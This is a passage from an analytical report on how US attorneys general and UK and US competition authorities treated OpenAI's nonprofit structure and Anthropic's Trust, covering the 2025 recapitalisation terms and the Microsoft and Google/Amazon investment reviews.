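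Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had heavily influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it wouldn't override stronger state laws. If Congress passes a law in 2027, no one will be able to isolate the effect of OpenAI dropping its profit caps, because the law will also follow an election, a serious breach and three more years of progress in AI.

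## How attorneys general and competition authorities treated the structures

By October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California had spent months negotiating with OpenAI over who could appoint its directors and what those directors had to consider. They were involved because OpenAI's parent was a charity and they were responsible for supervising charities. No AI law at the time let a state official decide either question, and California's new SB 53 did not address them.

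Competition authorities were examining in the same period whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In the United States, OpenAI's unusual structure seems to have helped Microsoft avoid an advance review of its biggest investment, although the same structure brought more scrutiny from attorneys general.

### Where the attorneys general got their power

Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its purpose and protect its assets. It left protecting the beneficiaries to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) applies this to OpenAI, with "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries and Attorney General Kathleen Jennings as their representative.

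California's charity statute also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that ended California Attorney General Rob Bonta's review relies on that statute and mentions no AI law.

An ordinary company can reorganize without satisfying the attorney general of California or Delaware. In 2015, when there was still little to supervise, OpenAI's founders accepted supervision by both offices by choosing the nonprofit form.

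Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert but more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with Bonta. Her office wanted the safety mission to come before investors' interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair deal in both money and access to OpenAI's technology.

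### How the open letter used the Senate testimony

The April 2025 open letter *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman's Senate testimony that the structure "ensures" OpenAI's focus on its mission. It sets out all five provisions he listed and his statement that the nonprofit would govern AGI. It also quotes Brockman telling the House in 2018 that the technology "belongs to everyone".

The signatories compared these statements with OpenAI's plan and concluded that the plan would end the mission's priority over profit and the directors' enforceable duty to the public. They thought it would probably also end the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI. They could not tell whether OpenAI would keep an independent majority on the board, or whether it would honor its charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI.

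The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out why OpenAI was treating these safeguards as obstacles by September 2024, sixteen months after Altman had presented them as important to the mission. OpenAI's partial answer was that investors and staff wanted ordinary shares, which its competitors could offer. The signatories replied that simpler shares did not obviously require the nonprofit to give up control. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a plan that separated the two issues by abolishing the profit caps but keeping nonprofit control.

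The letter was probably not the main cause of that change. Jennings's review was already six months old, and her office attributes the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The letter may have made it easier for them to hold out, but the official documents don't show whether it did, and neither mentions Altman's testimony.

In court, Altman's testimony would have mattered less than OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. According to the letter, Delaware judges consider outside evidence of a charter's meaning only if its text is ambiguous. California judges are somewhat more willing to consider it. The signatories thought OpenAI's text was plain, so they did not need the testimony to establish the charity's purpose. It was more useful for showing that OpenAI now wanted to remove something it had recently described as essential.

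The signatories also argued that no price could make up for losing control, and cited a dispute over the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the company, and the court doubted that even a premium price would be adequate. The comparison is imperfect because the Hershey trust existed to run a school. If anything, the argument is stronger for OpenAI, where control of the company was a direct means of pursuing the charity's purpose.

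### What the two offices required

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October 2025, a day after the date on California's memorandum. Both offices agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation, but neither formally approved it. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's statement a critical regulatory hurdle. OpenAI had good reason to make concessions because part of SoftBank's investment depended on completing the recapitalisation by the end of the year.

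Under both sets of terms, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though neither document describes that power as exclusive. The nonprofit's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N. California's memorandum says the nonprofit's board may decide to give up these shares, so the terms preserve nonprofit control but don't make it permanent.

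The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can stop the company from releasing a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. California also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

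On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. For example, if the committee wanted another month of tests on a new model, the directors could not consider that the delay would cost $500 million in sales. On ordinary business matters, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription, they can weigh investors' interests like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. Many decisions, such as how fast to train the next model, involve both safety and ordinary business, so much depends on how they are classified.

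OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the nonprofit's rights to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Delaware gets three weeks' advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice is weaker than a veto, and three weeks is a short time to study a transaction that might resemble the one Delaware spent a year on. But the California attorney general can demand more information, hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and restart the notice period if a notice is incomplete.

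The settlement gave the letter's signatories some of what they had asked the attorneys general to protect.

| What the signatories wanted | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leaders of the company owe a duty to the mission | Yes for the nonprofit's directors; for the company's directors, the mission is the only consideration on safety and security |
| Profit and competition always come second | Only on safety and security |
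| Attorneys general can enforce the duty | Yes, through the nonprofit and California's memorandum |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop and assist a rival | The company must publish and use the charter that contains it |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No, though the nonprofit gets access to the company's technology |

The attorneys general secured control over safety but let the nonprofit exchange its claim on extraordinary profits for shares. California's decision was conditional on that exchange being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

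### Reactions to the terms and how they can be enforced

Senator Chris Coons praised a solution that kept "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests" in control (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The Delaware Office of the Governor went further and welcomed an agreement for OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit" (*Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). That is misleading, because a for-profit company makes ChatGPT, and its investors' returns are no longer capped. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the company had made several changes as a result of the talks and was better for them.

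Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen disagreed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, which counts against this claim, but Altman returned within days, so Weissman's complaint has some merit.

The overlap allowed between the two boards is a reason to share his doubts. Delaware and California required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The other directors may serve on both boards and so supervise themselves. California's response was annual training for these directors on their duty to the mission, provided by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

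The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors. Altman had told the senators that independent directors held no equity, but California's memorandum does not specifically forbid them to own shares. It does not count employees or managers as independent, but otherwise lets the board decide whether a director has an interest that could compromise his or her judgment.

California can at least take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco if the company breaks their memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's consent. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general's staff could use these meetings to ask whether OpenAI has ever rejected its safety committee's recommendations, a question Senator Blumenthal had to send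 the company by letter in September 2026.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office recorded that it was relying on the accuracy of OpenAI's information and reserved its rights, while no comparable condition applied to what Altman told the Senate.

These demands are heavier than those an ordinary AI company faces, much as economic models predict for firms that profess a public mission. But charity law gave the officials their leverage, and they would have had it even if OpenAI's executives had never mentioned the mission in public.

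### Why Microsoft did not have to notify its investment

American law requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of many large deals, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023 without notifying either agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft's answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), a Bloomberg report, cited an unnamed person who said that Microsoft had not gained control under US law and that OpenAI was a nonprofit, so the law on "noncorporate entities" exempted the deal whatever its value. Fortune (2024) repeated this explanation and credited Bloomberg, so both accounts rest on the same anonymous source.

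The explanation confuses two meanings of "noncorporate". OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, but the relevant legal form is that of the for-profit arm Microsoft invested in, which became a limited liability company in 2023. In *Acquisition of interest in non-corporate entity which would not confer control*, a December 2022 FTC email to an unnamed inquirer, Shaffer (2022) wrote that a buyer must report an interest in such an entity only if it gains control, "regardless of the size of the transaction". Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide, gives the same rule for limited liability companies and partnerships, and notes that even a small share of a corporation's voting stock may be reportable. Neither source makes the exemption depend on charitable status.

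The federal rules define control of a limited liability company as a right to at least half of its profits, or to at least half of its assets if it is dissolved. Board seats are not part of this definition, so Altman's argument to the senators that Microsoft had no board seat was irrelevant to whether Microsoft had to file. The Los Angeles Times reported that Microsoft would receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap. That would put Microsoft just below the threshold, but the contracts were confidential and outsiders could not check.

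If Microsoft had spent its $10 billion on a tenth of the voting shares in an ordinary corporation, it would normally have had to notify the authorities and wait before completing the purchase. But an ordinary company can also avoid this requirement by selling non-voting shares, as Anthropic did with Google. OpenAI's nonprofit contributed only indirectly, because it led OpenAI to offer investors capped profit shares in a subsidiary instead of ordinary stock, and those profit shares happened to fall under a more lenient notification rule.

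Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the technology giants of structuring AI investments to avoid merger filings. Shaffer's email also warned that a separate rule forbids structuring a deal for that purpose. OpenAI adopted its partnership form in 2019 to raise money under a charity's control, so it probably did not choose that form to avoid a merger filing. The wish to avoid one could still have influenced the terms of later investments.

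The deal was still subject to antitrust law despite the exemption. Mitch Stoltz, an antitrust specialist, pointed out in GZERO Media that the FTC's powers are not limited to outright mergers. But the agencies lost automatic notice and time to object before the money was transferred. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships.

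### What Britain's competition authority decided

A Microsoft spokesperson said in December 2023 that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI". Germany's competition authority had already found that the investment, despite its unusual structure, gave Microsoft a "material competitive influence". It declined to review the deal only because OpenAI had too little business in Germany.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took 15 months to reach a similar view. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI, meaning it could affect the company's commercial policy, but not de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy. The CMA also recognizes a third level of power over a company, legal control, which is a controlling stake.

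In the decision, the officials treated nonprofit control mainly as a fact about who runs OpenAI. They noted that Microsoft's voting rights covered only typical investor protections and that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's management. They also gave the nonprofit a little weight as one of the limits on Microsoft's influence. By January 2025 its board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, and the officials thought its decision-making might be "subject to more oversight than it has been historically".

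The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave credit for the independence of OpenAI's board, which an ordinary company with the same directors could also have earned. Its decision mentions OpenAI's mission and profit cap only in describing the company. The CMA looked to "the substance rather than the legal form", and gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

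The decision also records that agreements from 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used that right, and the January 2023 agreements did not include it. Altman was therefore correct when he testified four months later that Microsoft had no board seat, but he did not mention that it had recently had the right to appoint a director, which senators might have wanted to know.

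Altman's description of OpenAI as "an entirely independent company" looks weaker. In the first half of 2023, around the time he testified, OpenAI went to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision omits confidential details, so Microsoft's exact role is unclear. On Altman's dismissal that November, the officials concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver", though he might not have returned without its support.

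OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told officials that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. Microsoft then acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. In September 2024 OpenAI made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was planning its restructuring by then and may have wanted a regulator to help loosen Microsoft's hold, so its later account was also self-interested.

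Timing protected Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI more than nonprofit control did. Material influence can be enough for a British merger review, but the CMA had missed the deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019. It could therefore act only if that influence had since grown into control. If the CMA had investigated in time, the charity's control of OpenAI would not have prevented a finding of material influence, though the CMA would still have needed to show that the deal met the other legal tests.

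TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics suspected government pressure on regulators to favor growth had affected the outcome. The law firm Macfarlanes instead stressed how much internal evidence the officials had examined and how often the partnership had changed. Both explanations can be true, but neither gives OpenAI's nonprofit a larger role in the outcome.

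### Anthropic's Trust and the FTC report

Anthropic's structure mattered even less. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) closed the case solely because the deal fell below the size thresholds for review. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not supply 25% or more of any relevant market. The decision describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation but draws no conclusion from that and never mentions the Trust.

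The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic had confirmed that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust "currently works, or previously has worked, at Google". A footnote in the decision repeats Anthropic's own description of the Trust.

The officials thus considered the Trust as a route by which Google might gain influence, and did not credit it with keeping Google out. They relied instead on the facts that Google's shares had no votes, other investors had similar consultation rights, and Anthropic bought computing power from more than one supplier. TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* quotes a statement in which Anthropic called its independence "integral both to our public benefit mission and to serving our customers", but the officials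 did not adopt that reasoning in their decision.

In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of the same three partnerships. Its summary of findings covers equity, consultation rights, exclusivity, shared technology and commitments to spend investors' money on the investors' own cloud services. It does not list nonprofit control or the Trust among the findings. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, and said the agreements left open the possibility of the cloud companies one day buying their partners outright. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

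| Decision | Main ground | Part played by the mission structure |
|---|---|---|
| No US notification of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2023 | Reportedly, no control of a non-corporate entity | Indirect, because it led OpenAI to sell profit shares |
| Britain on Amazon and Anthropic, 2024 | Turnover and market share too small | None |
| Britain on Google and Anthropic, 2024 | No material influence | Anthropic confirmed that no trustee was known to have worked at Google |
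| Britain on Microsoft and OpenAI, 2025 | High influence, but not control | A larger, mostly independent nonprofit board was one limit among several |

### Legal form and executives' statements

OpenAI's legal form explains most of how attorneys general and competition authorities treated it. Its charitable status gave two attorneys general power over the restructuring, and because its subsidiary was not a corporation, Microsoft probably did not have to file in advance in the United States. Neither result depended on Altman's having described the structure to a senator.

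Sam Altman's statements as OpenAI's chief executive were most clearly useful to its opponents. The letter's signatories could quote him on why the safeguards mattered, and OpenAI then had to explain why it no longer needed them. That gave the attorneys general a good argument, but they could act on it only because OpenAI was a charity and they had the power to enforce its charitable purpose.

Competition officials had less need to rely on what executives said, because they could compare it with the companies' contracts and emails. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the CMA similar accounts of how a consent clause worked. The CMA then examined numerous cases in the companies' internal documents and later submissions from OpenAI, and concluded that Microsoft did have influence in that area.
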